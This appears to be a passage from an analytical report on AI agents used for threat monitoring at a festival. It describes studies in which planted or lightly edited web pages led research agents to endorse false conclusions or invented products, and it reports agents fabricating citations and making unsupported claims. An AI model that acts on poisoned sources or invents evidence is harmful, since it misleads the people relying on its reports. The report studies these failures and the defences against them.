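Defences helped only partly. Without any defence, the three models on DeerFlow endorsed the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. An instruction to verify important claims reduced this to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. With both defences, the rate was 15–62%. One model endorsed the false conclusion more often with both defences than with either alone, possibly because the second agent searched the same contaminated material and found the false documents again.

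Training might also teach agents to resist false documents. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in a simulated web where some pages are false and others change over time, but the paper contains no results yet.

The 54.7% figure probably overstates the risk on well-covered subjects. Many of the false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, and few web pages deny the existence of a feature that nobody has heard of. More pages would contradict a false claim about a famous event, but there might be none to contradict a rumour about one trader's van at a local festival.

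### Small edits and invented criteria

People already try to influence what agents find, often to sell something. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured the effect of small edits to pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads. The researchers named the attack WARP and simulated it by intercepting the search results of three open-source agents, without changing any real page. The agents answered 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

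| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the edited text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Share of those runs whose report named the invented product or service | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Share of all reports that named it | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

These results come from adding about 13 words to the search snippet of a single page. The researchers also tested agents that read whole Reddit threads instead, this time editing three pages. The invented product or service appeared in 18–31% of all reports, although the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

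After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of medical supplement forums reported seeing similar attempts. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of the reports (10%) mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the rates may be lower for current systems. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without putting false content on the real web. They found that user-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so exposure to false content probably differs a lot between products.

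The simplest defence is to block sites where anyone can post. Doing this for Co-STORM lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. Blocking would be useless at the festival, because threats are most likely to appear on user-written pages. Software that looks for unnatural text didn't work either. The edited snippets were more fluent than real comments, so such a filter would tend to remove the real ones.

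False content can also change how an agent compares its options. Luo and colleagues tested this in 3,520 simulated research runs with fictional products, one of which was clearly the best. Without planted pages, the agents always recommended that product. Some planted pages simply praised a weaker product. The agents cited these pages in nearly every run but ranked the weaker product first in only 0–6% of reports, because other sources contradicted the praise.

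Other planted pages introduced an invented measure of quality on which the weaker product did well. That product became the top pick in 16% of reports when the subject had plenty of other coverage and in 28% when it had little. At least 96% of the reports mentioned the measure. The reviews didn't mention it, so they couldn't contradict it.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose the weaker product in 2.5% of reports with plenty of coverage and 7.5% with little, compared with 22.5% and 47.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash. DeepSeek also included the invented measure in its reports, but rarely based its ranking on it.

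Luo and colleagues tested four defences on these two models, which chose the weaker product in 20.0% of reports without any defence:

| Defence | Weaker product is top pick | Best product is top pick when nothing is planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard pages that contain commands to an AI | 20.0% | 100% |
| Drop queries that stray from the original question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
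| Mark evidence that traces back to a single site | 15.0% | 100% |

Checking the pages for commands failed because they contained none. Cross-checking worked best, but partly because it led the agents to make no recommendation, which also happened in 12.5% of runs where nothing was planted. Marking evidence that came from only one site did no harm, but it gave almost no protection once two sites mentioned the invented measure.

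The experiment used a small artificial web and a simple agent, so its percentages don't predict how often this would happen with a commercial product. The mechanism is still relevant to the festival because the team hasn't defined "credible". If the agent takes its definition from a web page, whoever wrote that page helps decide which threats the team hears about. Writing the criteria into the goal would make that less likely.

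### State-linked sites

Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that China's military probably worries that foreign agencies could use generative AI to mislead its open-source analysts. It adds that Chinese agencies could do the same to others.

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, is the best-known example of state-linked sites that may be aimed at language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* used different questions and chatbots and found a rate of about 5%. It attributed the problem mainly to a lack of reliable pages on some subjects, rather than to successful manipulation.

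Those figures probably differ largely because NewsGuard asked specifically about claims that the network had spread. Both studies tested 2025 chatbots, not agents doing long-term monitoring. They measured what the chatbots repeated, so they don't establish why somebody built the sites. But the thin-coverage explanation fits Luo and colleagues' result that planted pages did more damage when an agent had fewer other pages to read.

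### Three reports or one report three times

Networks of this kind publish the same story on many sites, which can make one claim look like several. This also happens without any intent to deceive. If a local news site, a radio station and a travel blog all report the stolen canisters, the agent may treat this as confirmation, although all three might have taken the story from the same forum post.

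To see how much this matters, suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the story is true, or odds of 1:9. Suppose also that each report is four times likelier to appear if the story is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, *L*. If the reports are independent, the agent can multiply:

odds after three reports = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ = 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

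Odds of 64:9 are a probability of 64/73, or about 88%.

If the news site, the radio station and the blog copied the forum post without checking it, there is only one report. Once the post exists, they would repeat it whether or not it was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1:

odds after one report and its copies = 1/9 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/9

That is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. With an alert threshold of 50%, the agent would send an alert only if it counted the copies as separate reports.

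Real cases often fall somewhere in between. If the radio station phoned the trader before broadcasting the story, its report adds some evidence. If the call makes the report as informative as an independent one, the odds become 16:9, a probability of 64%. The agent therefore needs to find out what each publisher did to check the story, which it can't learn by counting websites.

Models are poor at making this distinction unaided. Schuster and colleagues gave models a claim from a government source and a conflicting claim from social media, then repeated the social media claim. Even when both copies came from the same user, the repetition shifted the models' answers towards that claim by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models ended up preferring it. When the claim appeared only once, under two users' names, the shift was just 6 points. The models responded much more to repeated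 text than to the number of people making the claim.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Further training reduced the effect by up to 79.2% in one small model. The models tested were older and answered without extended reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

The festival agent's filter already groups reposts into one event. It could also look for shared phrases, photos and mistakes, then give the model one item with a list of everyone who repeated it. But if three people really saw the theft and described it in similar words, merging their reports would lower the estimated chance that the theft happened from 88% to 31%.

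### Evidence that the agent makes up

Agents sometimes cite sources that don't exist. They are expected to support every sentence with a citation, and when they lack one, they may invent one that looks plausible.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems from 2025 had cited. They classified an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. By this test, 3–13% of the addresses were invented. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these addresses may once have existed.

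The two deep research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The agents differed widely, with a rate of 13.3% for Gemini's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Gemini's agent also cited the most, at about 113 web addresses per question, so a long list of references doesn't mean an agent was careful.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, each model's share of broken links fell below 1%, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

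A link can work even though the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it, and this problem is much harder to fix than a broken link. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied it in three leading open-source research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which pass text along until a final agent, the orchestrator, assembles the report. The researchers compared a sample of each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as an error if the material didn't fully support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

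| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy extracts from pages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Write chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents seem to make more errors when they have to combine sources and keep track of where each fact came from. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarised one page at a time and made relatively few errors. AI-Q summarised all the pages from a search together, and 62.0% of its sentences had a problem.

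Most of the orchestrators' errors were faulty citations rather than fabrications. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final report, and about 31% of its errors were statements that its material didn't fully support. These figures are approximate, because the model that checked the reports agreed with human judges on only 76% of 50 sampled sentences. They are much higher than the 4% fabrication rate in Palmieri and colleagues' survey, but that survey measured something narrower under easier conditions.

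Keeping better track of sources may not be enough. *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026), a post on the Predictive Defense blog, describes a team of AI agents built as a weekend project. One agent picked sources from a database that gave each a trust score, and the score stayed with the information through the final analysis. Another collected passages word for word without knowing the question, so that it couldn't favour evidence for a particular answer. It had to label anything from the open web as unverified.

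Dimyanoglu judged that the system didn't work, but one practitioner's test of one model is weak evidence of what agents in general can do. Hirsch and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence and also point to specific fixes.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two of these repairs. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and they gave it original extracts instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points, and the quality of the reports didn't fall. The gain was modest, but the second repair would be easy to apply at the festival. Each alert could include the original post, its address and the time the agent read it, with the agent's summary underneath. If the agent has no post to attach, the alert should leave that space empty.

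## From evidence to a threat score: why automated assessments go wrong

Attaching the original post to an alert lets the duty officer check what somebody wrote, but not how dangerous the writer is. Suppose the agent has correctly found that the angriest food trader lost a pitch, has posted furiously about the organisers, still has a vehicle pass, and has asked when the generators get refuelled. It can still go badly wrong when it turns those four facts into a score of 85 out of 100.

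### From four facts to a police visit

The agent has to take five steps to get from the facts to a recommendation, although it may run through them in a single paragraph of reasoning.

| Step | What the agent does with the trader | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Choose indicators | Looks for a grievance, access to the site and an interest in fuel | Studies of past attackers |
| Infer intent and capability | Treats the pass as a way in and the refuelling question as planning | The pass is a fact, but the planning is a guess |
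| Combine the indicators | Adds points for each one | Often just the designer's or the model's judgement |
| Produce a score or written judgement | Writes "85, high risk" | Data, if somebody has compared old scores with what happened |
| Attach an action | Recommends a police visit | Law, policy and the cost of a mistake |

Indicators chosen from studies of attackers can be misleading. Even if 90% of attackers aired a grievance beforehand, that doesn't mean someone who airs one is likely to attack. The likelihood also depends on how many harmless people air grievances, and there may be dozens at a festival that has just cancelled some traders' pitches.

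Records such as a vehicle pass often provide evidence of capability, but an agent usually has to infer intent from a person's words, and the same words can fit several intentions. For example, someone planning a fire might ask when the generators get refuelled, but so might a food vendor who needs to keep a freezer running.

Combining the indicators requires a theory of how they relate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one festival-goer in 50,000 is a real threat, that a grievance makes this ten times more likely, and that a vehicle pass and a question about fuel each make it five times more likely. Multiplying gives 10 × 5 × 5 = 250, which raises the chance that the trader is a threat to about 1 in 200. But food traders normally have passes and ask about fuel for their generators. If both indicators only show that this person is a food trader, the agent should count them once, and the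 chance drops to about 1 in 1,000. Nobody on the safety team has the data to decide which calculation is right.

*AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a prototype that automates most of this chain. It codes indicators, justifies each one, estimates a probability and writes up the risk. Its coding of warning behaviours closely matched that of human raters, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that its probability estimates are right.

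### Rating events

An agent may have to assess an event ("there is a fire by the north gate") or a person ("the trader may start a fire"). For the event, it can look for photos and other witnesses, and the facts usually become clear within hours. For the trader, it has to predict the actions of someone who may never have meant the threat or may change their mind. Threat assessors distinguish making a threat from posing one, because many people who make threats never act and some attackers never threaten anyone.

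*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 486 reports of computer attacks and other malicious activity from MISP, a platform where organisations share such reports. Specialists had rated the threat as low in 332 of the reported events, medium in 107 and high in 47. The models received definitions of the three levels and rated the same events.

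All ten models were less accurate than a rule that rates every event "low", which is right 68.3% of the time. The best model, Command-R+, was right 31.7% of the time. The models mostly erred by rating minor events as medium or high.

Accuracy flatters the "low" rule, since that rule never finds a serious event. Wang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on macro-F1, which gives each level equal weight. For one level, with precision *P* and recall *R*,

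F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and macro-F1 is the average over the three levels. The "low" rule has an F1 of 0.81 for low events and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.27. Only two of the ten models did better, and the higher score was 0.31.

Further training on 333 events, with equal numbers from each level, raised the best macro-F1 to 0.57. That is a real improvement, but the model's accuracy was 70.4%, so it rated only about ten more events correctly than the "low" rule did. When the researchers trained models on all 1,136 events, about two thirds of which were low, the models rated more than 90% of events "low". The mix of levels in the training data therefore acted as another hidden threshold.

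The format of the reports also affected accuracy. Gemma-3-12B was right 4.5% of the time when it read events in a computer data format, and 20.8% when it read the same facts as plain text with headings. Part of the difference may come from answers given in the wrong format rather than from worse judgement.

These are small or old models, and the specialists' ratings are subjective, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Models can also rate risk lower than experts do. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated the risk in 18 cybersecurity scenarios at 1.94 on average, while human experts gave 3.60. A team therefore has to measure a model's bias on its own kind of case, because always subtracting a few points won't correct it.

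### Assessing people

Models can be good at recognising threatening language. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) trained three small models further for this task. The models outperformed older methods, and the two best did so even when the test data contained very few threatening texts. But recognising a threat in a text is easier than working out whether its writer will carry it out.

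To answer that second question, professionals use structured guides. One, TRAP-18, covers 18 indicators of ideologically motivated violence by individuals. Eight are warning behaviours, such as fixation on a person or cause, or "leakage" (telling a third party about a plan to attack). The other ten are background characteristics, such as a personal grievance or thwarted career goals. A trained assessor uses the guide to organise the evidence and then judges the risk.

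Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, gave ChatGPT-4o a summary of the guide and 2,850 words of anonymised material from one real case. Two experts coded the same material, which took them 2.5 and 3 hours. ChatGPT took less than two minutes and matched both experts on all eight warning behaviours.

The background characteristics were harder for both the experts and ChatGPT. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.58. ChatGPT's kappa was 0.62 with one expert and 0.23 with the other, so how well it appeared to perform depended on which expert the researchers treated as correct.

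Acklin and colleagues then ran the same case through ChatGPT five times. Three of the eight warning behaviours changed:

| Warning behaviour | Experts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Identification with attackers or a cause | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Last resort | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |

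Only the third and fifth runs matched the experts on all eight. The errors could matter a great deal, because "last resort" means that a person feels compelled to act now. ChatGPT also found a history of criminal violence in one of the five runs, although the case file was the same each time. The researchers had asked in the prompt for the least random setting, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may not have applied it.

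ChatGPT was also told to code an indicator as absent if the evidence for it wasn't clear. This is a cautious rule for a full case file. An agent that used it on the open web would code the trader as having no plan because it hadn't found one, and the same rule would make a secretive attacker look safe.

The study covered a single case, which fit TRAP-18 poorly because the man had a severe paranoid psychosis and no political cause. J. Reid Meloy, who co-wrote the study, owns TRAP-18 and earns income from it. Acklin and colleagues measured how ChatGPT coded indicators and left the question of whether the codes predict violence to later research.

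Meloy (2026), in *Extremism, Terrorism, and Mental Disorder*, calls the assessment of targeted violence an "empirically robust discipline". That may be right for trained assessors, but there is less evidence about what happens after an assessment. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) notes that few studies have examined attacks by students whom schools had already assessed. Such attacks are rare compared with threats. Riedman, who studies school shootings, estimates that there are about 100,000 threats against US schools a year.

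Assessors also usually see people whom somebody has already reported. An agent that scans every account sees a far higher proportion of harmless people, so a larger share of those it flags will be harmless, even if it judges each case as well as an expert.

### Twenty threats among a million accounts

Suppose the agent scores 1,000,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to people who pose a real threat. It has a recall of 95%, so it finds 19 of them. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags about 10,000 harmless people:

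precision = 19 / (19 + 10,000) ≈ 0.19%

About one in 527 flagged people is a real threat. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the agent flags about 1,000 harmless people, and one in 54 flagged people is a real threat. The table shows how long human reviewers would need to check everyone the agent flags, at 15 minutes each for a quick check and 2.75 hours each for a full assessment, which was the average for the two experts in Acklin and colleagues' study.

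| False positive rate | Real threats found | False alarms | Precision | Quick checks | Full assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 of 20 | 10,000 | 0.19% | 2,505 hours | 27,600 hours |
| 0.1% | 19 of 20 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 255 hours | 2,800 hours |

The festival watch lasts three days. If each reviewer works eight hours a day, the quick checks would take 104 people at the higher rate and 11 at the lower one. Full assessments at the higher rate would take one person about 15 years.

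Perfect recall would barely help, because the agent would catch only one more real threat and still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of the flagged people to be real threats, the agent could flag only about one in every 53,000 harmless people. A false positive rate of 1% is already optimistic compared with GPT-4o's performance in CyberThreat-Eval, where it accepted 45% of irrelevant articles. The model was also better at explaining how an attack worked than at naming the attackers.

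Adding a second test can raise precision much more than slightly improving the first. Suppose another system, also with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, examines everyone the first one flagged. It would keep 18 of the 19 real threats and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless people, raising precision to 15%. But this works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If the second one uses the same posts and misinterprets the same slang, it could confirm most of the first one's errors.

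The numbers also grow with time. If a harmless person has a 0.01% chance of being flagged on any day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.6%

Over a three-day festival, a harmless person has only a 0.03% chance of being flagged. But permanent monitoring of a million harmless people would flag about 100 a day and nearly 36,000 different people in a year.

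False flags on different days probably aren't independent, because people tend to keep their jobs, hobbies and ways of writing. In the extreme case, the agent would flag the same 100 people every day. Far fewer people would then be falsely flagged, but each of them would be flagged 365 times a year. A reviewer who sees the drummer's name for the fortieth time may also start to think the suspicion is justified, although all 40 flags come from the same misreading.

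### Airline passengers in the EU

The EU publishes rare official figures on large-scale screening. Under its 2016 directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking details to a national office before a flight. Software compares the details with watch lists and with patterns that officials associate with crime. Staff must review every match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) gives examples of such patterns. Passengers may attract attention if they book through an agency that traffickers are known to use, take a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or carry luggage that doesn't suit the length of their stay. The document describes these as anonymous scenarios, not profiles of individuals, but a match still attaches suspicion to a named passenger.

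| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 2,500 (0.25%) | 5,900 (0.59%) |
| Remained after staff review | 400 (0.04%) | 1,100 (0.11%) |
| Share of flags that staff dropped | 84% | 81% |

The European Commission reads these figures as evidence that the system is targeted, since only about one passenger in 900 came to the attention of police or other authorities in 2019. That ratio fairly describes how many people the system affects, but it doesn't measure precision, because the figures don't show how many of the remaining 1,100 had done anything wrong.

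The 81% isn't an exact measure of false alarms either, because some of the discarded matches may have been correct. One country reported that it had to discard most of its matches because bookings often lack a date of birth, which made checking identities too laborious. Adding dates of birth would prevent many false matches, but it would also require authorities to collect more personal data about everyone.

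Austria's early figures are worse. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, cites a reply from the national passenger data office that covers about 7.6 million records from February to mid-May 2019. The system produced about 490 matches a day, or roughly 50,000 in total if that average held. Staff confirmed 51 of them, about one in 1,000, and intervened at an airport in 30 cases.

EDRi campaigns against this kind of surveillance, but the numbers come from the authorities. The difference from the EU average may partly reflect how countries define a confirmed match, since one may count a match when the name is right and another only when the person is wanted. The Commission warns that the national statistics aren't standardised.

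Its report also includes successes. In one case, a pattern based on earlier smugglers led officers to a previously unknown passenger with 4 kg of heroin. The method can therefore find people whom a watch list would miss, but the countries chose which cases to report, so these cases don't show how often it does.

These figures are old, and they predate a ruling in which the EU's highest court restricted the system.

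### What AI's forecasting record means for a threat watch

AI does much better at forecasting political and economic events than at the threat tests above. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

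ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the questions come from the conflict database ACLED, so the result has some bearing on forecasts of political violence.

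Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares improving machines with predictions superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the point is sound, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the difference in dates becomes less reliable over time.

A live contest now gives a similar result, which weakens the objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the 2026 contest.

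In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support this change of mind.

A festival team could use this skill to ask, "Will more than 200 people block the access road on Friday?" AI forecasters handle this kind of question well because it has a deadline, a clear answer and plenty of comparable cases. The residents' protest may be easier to predict than anything about the trader.

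Skill at forecasting may not carry over to assessing individual threats. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to find out how its performance declines on other kinds. Results can differ even between sets of traditional questions. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than prediction markets on a harder set. Combining its forecasts with the markets' gave better results than the markets alone, so its forecasts still added useful information.

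A continuous watch also needs forecasts that respond properly to news. If the trader posts a photo from a beach 500 kilometres away, the threat score should fall at once. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. Newer systems may do better, but a good average score on separate questions doesn't show that they do.

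When events are very rare, an excellent Brier score can be meaningless. In the example of a million accounts, a system that gave everyone a 0% chance of being a threat would find none of the threats but still score 0.00002, which is almost perfect.

The team needs to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a score of 70 means a 70% chance, about 70 of every 100 posts with that score should be real threats. At the festival, only 7% of the posts that scored above 70 were real threats. The ranking could still be useful, since those posts were much more likely than average to be real threats, but an officer who read the score as a probability would overreact.

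Developers can correct such scores by comparing old ones with outcomes. AIA Forecaster does something similar, using statistical adjustments to counter its models' biases. But a threat watch at a city festival will never produce enough known outcomes for this. To check whether posts given a 0.2% chance of being threats really are threats 0.2% of the time, the team would need about 5,000 such posts to expect even ten real threats.

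Calibration alone isn't enough either. A system that gave every account the same 0.002% chance would be perfectly calibrated, because 20 in a million is 0.002%, but the team couldn't use it to decide whom to look at.

### Three mistakes that reached real people

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition software had matched a frame of the shop's security video with his old driving licence photo. Officers then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't witnessed the theft in person, and the contractor picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

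The contractor's choice added little evidence, though it looked like a second source, because the software had selected the photo for its resemblance to the man in the video and the contractor compared it with the same video. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face recognition match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

AI can also spread a false identification before investigators have named anyone. After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, named the wrong person as the suspect. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok did this before the authorities released the suspect's name. Grok later posted a correction, but users were already sharing the wrong person's name and face. An agent that searched X that evening could have found dozens of posts naming the same wrong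 person.

In the third case, human review caught the error but didn't prevent harm. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. Security staff checked the image and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't see the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the student. The company behind the system said it had worked as intended, which was true of the detection and review but not of what followed.

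A festival team could prevent that last failure by sending every cancellation to everyone who received the alert and requiring officers to check the alert's current status before acting on it. Both measures cost less than building a better detector.

### Why missed threats are harder to count

Reviewers examine only the accounts that the system flags, so they find its false alarms but not the threats it misses. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, the missed threat is one account among about 990,000 unflagged ones. A random check of 1,000 of them would have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

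Researchers face the same problem. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched the training data of language models for extremist texts and found that about one in 2,000 documents was extremist. The documents that its first filter rejected were hard to recheck, so this figure is only a lower limit.

The team will notice a missed threat if it ends in an attack, but most threats don't end in one. Someone may plan to set fire to the generators, lose their nerve at the gate and go home. The agent would have missed a real threat, but the team would record a weekend without incidents and might conclude that the agent worked.

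Intervention can also make it hard to tell whether a threat was real. If police visit the trader on Thursday and nothing happens on Saturday, they may have prevented a fire or bothered an innocent person. The team shouldn't automatically count the visit as a false alarm. It shouldn't count it as a success either, because the agent's record would then improve every time it sent police to someone harmless.

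People can set the threshold badly when they react to whichever error is more visible instead of comparing the consequences of both. Staff deal with false alarms every day, so they have a reason to raise the threshold until the complaints stop. After an attack, attention shifts to the missed threat, and managers may lower the threshold so far that reviewers can't keep up.

Suppose the agent finds 19 threats and raises 10,000 false alarms at a low threshold, and finds 16 threats and raises 1,000 false alarms at a higher one (the 16 is invented). The low threshold finds three more threats but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or 3,000 for each extra threat. It is the better choice only if missing a threat is more than 3,000 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

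How bad a false alarm is depends mostly on the action that follows. It also depends on who bears the cost, since some groups may receive more false alarms than others. Under the earlier rule, *F* / (*F* + *M*), an analyst should review anything above 0.2% if a miss (*M*) is 500 times as bad as a wasted review (*F*). If an unjustified police visit is 100 times as bad as a wasted review, the threshold for a visit is

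100 / (100 + 500) ≈ 17%

This assumes that the visit would prevent the attack and that nothing gentler would. With the invented chance of 1 in 200, or 0.5%, the trader's case would justify an analyst's time but not a police visit. A single score of 85 with a single threshold can't express that difference. The analyst could start by asking the organisers whether food traders normally need to know when the generators are refuelled.

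## How bias enters automated threat assessment

A phone call to the organisers may clear the trader, but if the agent gives high scores to everyone who writes like the trader, others will have the same problem. A system is biased when its errors consistently affect one group more than another. Some causes lie in the model and others in decisions people made before the model read any posts.

### Who is visible

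An agent has more chances to misread people who post more in public. A teenager who jokes about bombs on a public account can set off an alert at a festival, but the agent has no access to the same joke when an adult makes it in a private group.

Surveillance also changes who posts. Since 2025, US officials have checked the social media of a growing range of visa applicants. Three labour unions, which are suing over what they call viewpoint-based surveillance, asked their members how they had reacted. In the results summarised in the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), 217 of 257 non-citizens in the car workers' union and 43 of 54 in the teachers' union said they had changed their social media activity. Only a tiny share of members answered, and worried members were probably more likely to, so these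 rates may be too high. Still, an agent that reads public posts will find fewer posts from people who fear the consequences of posting.

The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) tells applicants in many visa categories to make their social media profiles public. The department added foreign journalists in October 2026. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the main court filing by the UAW, CWA and AFT unions, quotes a May 2025 cable about visa applicants travelling to Harvard. The cable told officers to consider whether a private account, or no online presence at all, "may be reflective of evasiveness". An officer following that instruction could suspect an applicant of hiding something because the applicant has never used social media.

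An agent can also find only what its search tools cover. In a 2022 purchasing document that the unions cite, the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, said that a tool called SocialNet searched more than 100 social networks. ICE said access to Facebook and Twitter was the most important. Such a tool will find more about people who use those two sites than about people who post elsewhere. The effect on different language groups is hard to measure because a tester would need to know what the tool had missed. It could be large, since missing evidence caused most of the errors in Liu and Zhu's live-web test.

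### What the requirement names as a threat

A model can read every post correctly and still produce biased alerts if the requirement is biased. A June 2025 State Department cable, also quoted in the complaint, told officers to look for student and exchange applicants with "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. It encouraged officers to consider refusing applicants whose posts showed "political activism", even if the posts might not make them legally ineligible.

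A senior consular official, John Armstrong, testified in an earlier case that support for terrorism could include calling Israel an "apartheid state" or calling for an arms embargo against it. He couldn't remember any concrete guidance on what counts as antisemitism. The law firm Littler notes that the government hasn't clearly stated what it would treat as a threat to national security or public safety.

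A separate policy from May 2025 treated certain jobs, including fact-checking, content moderation and misinformation research, as grounds for refusing a visa. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, reports that in December 2025 the government extended the policy to permanent residents, who could face deportation. A federal judge suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 as unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination, according to Biz Legal Services (2026).

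The festival team could make a similar mistake by asking the agent to flag "hostility towards the organisers". The agent would then flag most of the traders who had lost their pitches and most of the residents planning a protest, but it might miss someone who liked the organisers and planned to bring a knife. When the team tests a new wording on its old posts, it should therefore check whose posts the agent flags, as well as how many.

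### How models read dialect

In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but produced negative judgements when only dialect suggested it. The gap was widest in the newer models of the time, such as GPT-4.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, ran a test closer to threat assessment. They used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own vocabulary and grammar. Annotators marked the emotions in each tweet, and only African American speakers of the dialect decided the correct labels for the AAVE tweets. The researchers then measured how often models wrongly detected anger.

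The four best models all produced these false positives more than twice as often on AAVE tweets as on the others, and GPT-4o-mini did so 2.8 times as often. SpanEmo, a popular model for detecting emotions, had a false positive rate of 60% on AAVE tweets and 25% on the rest. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets as in the others.

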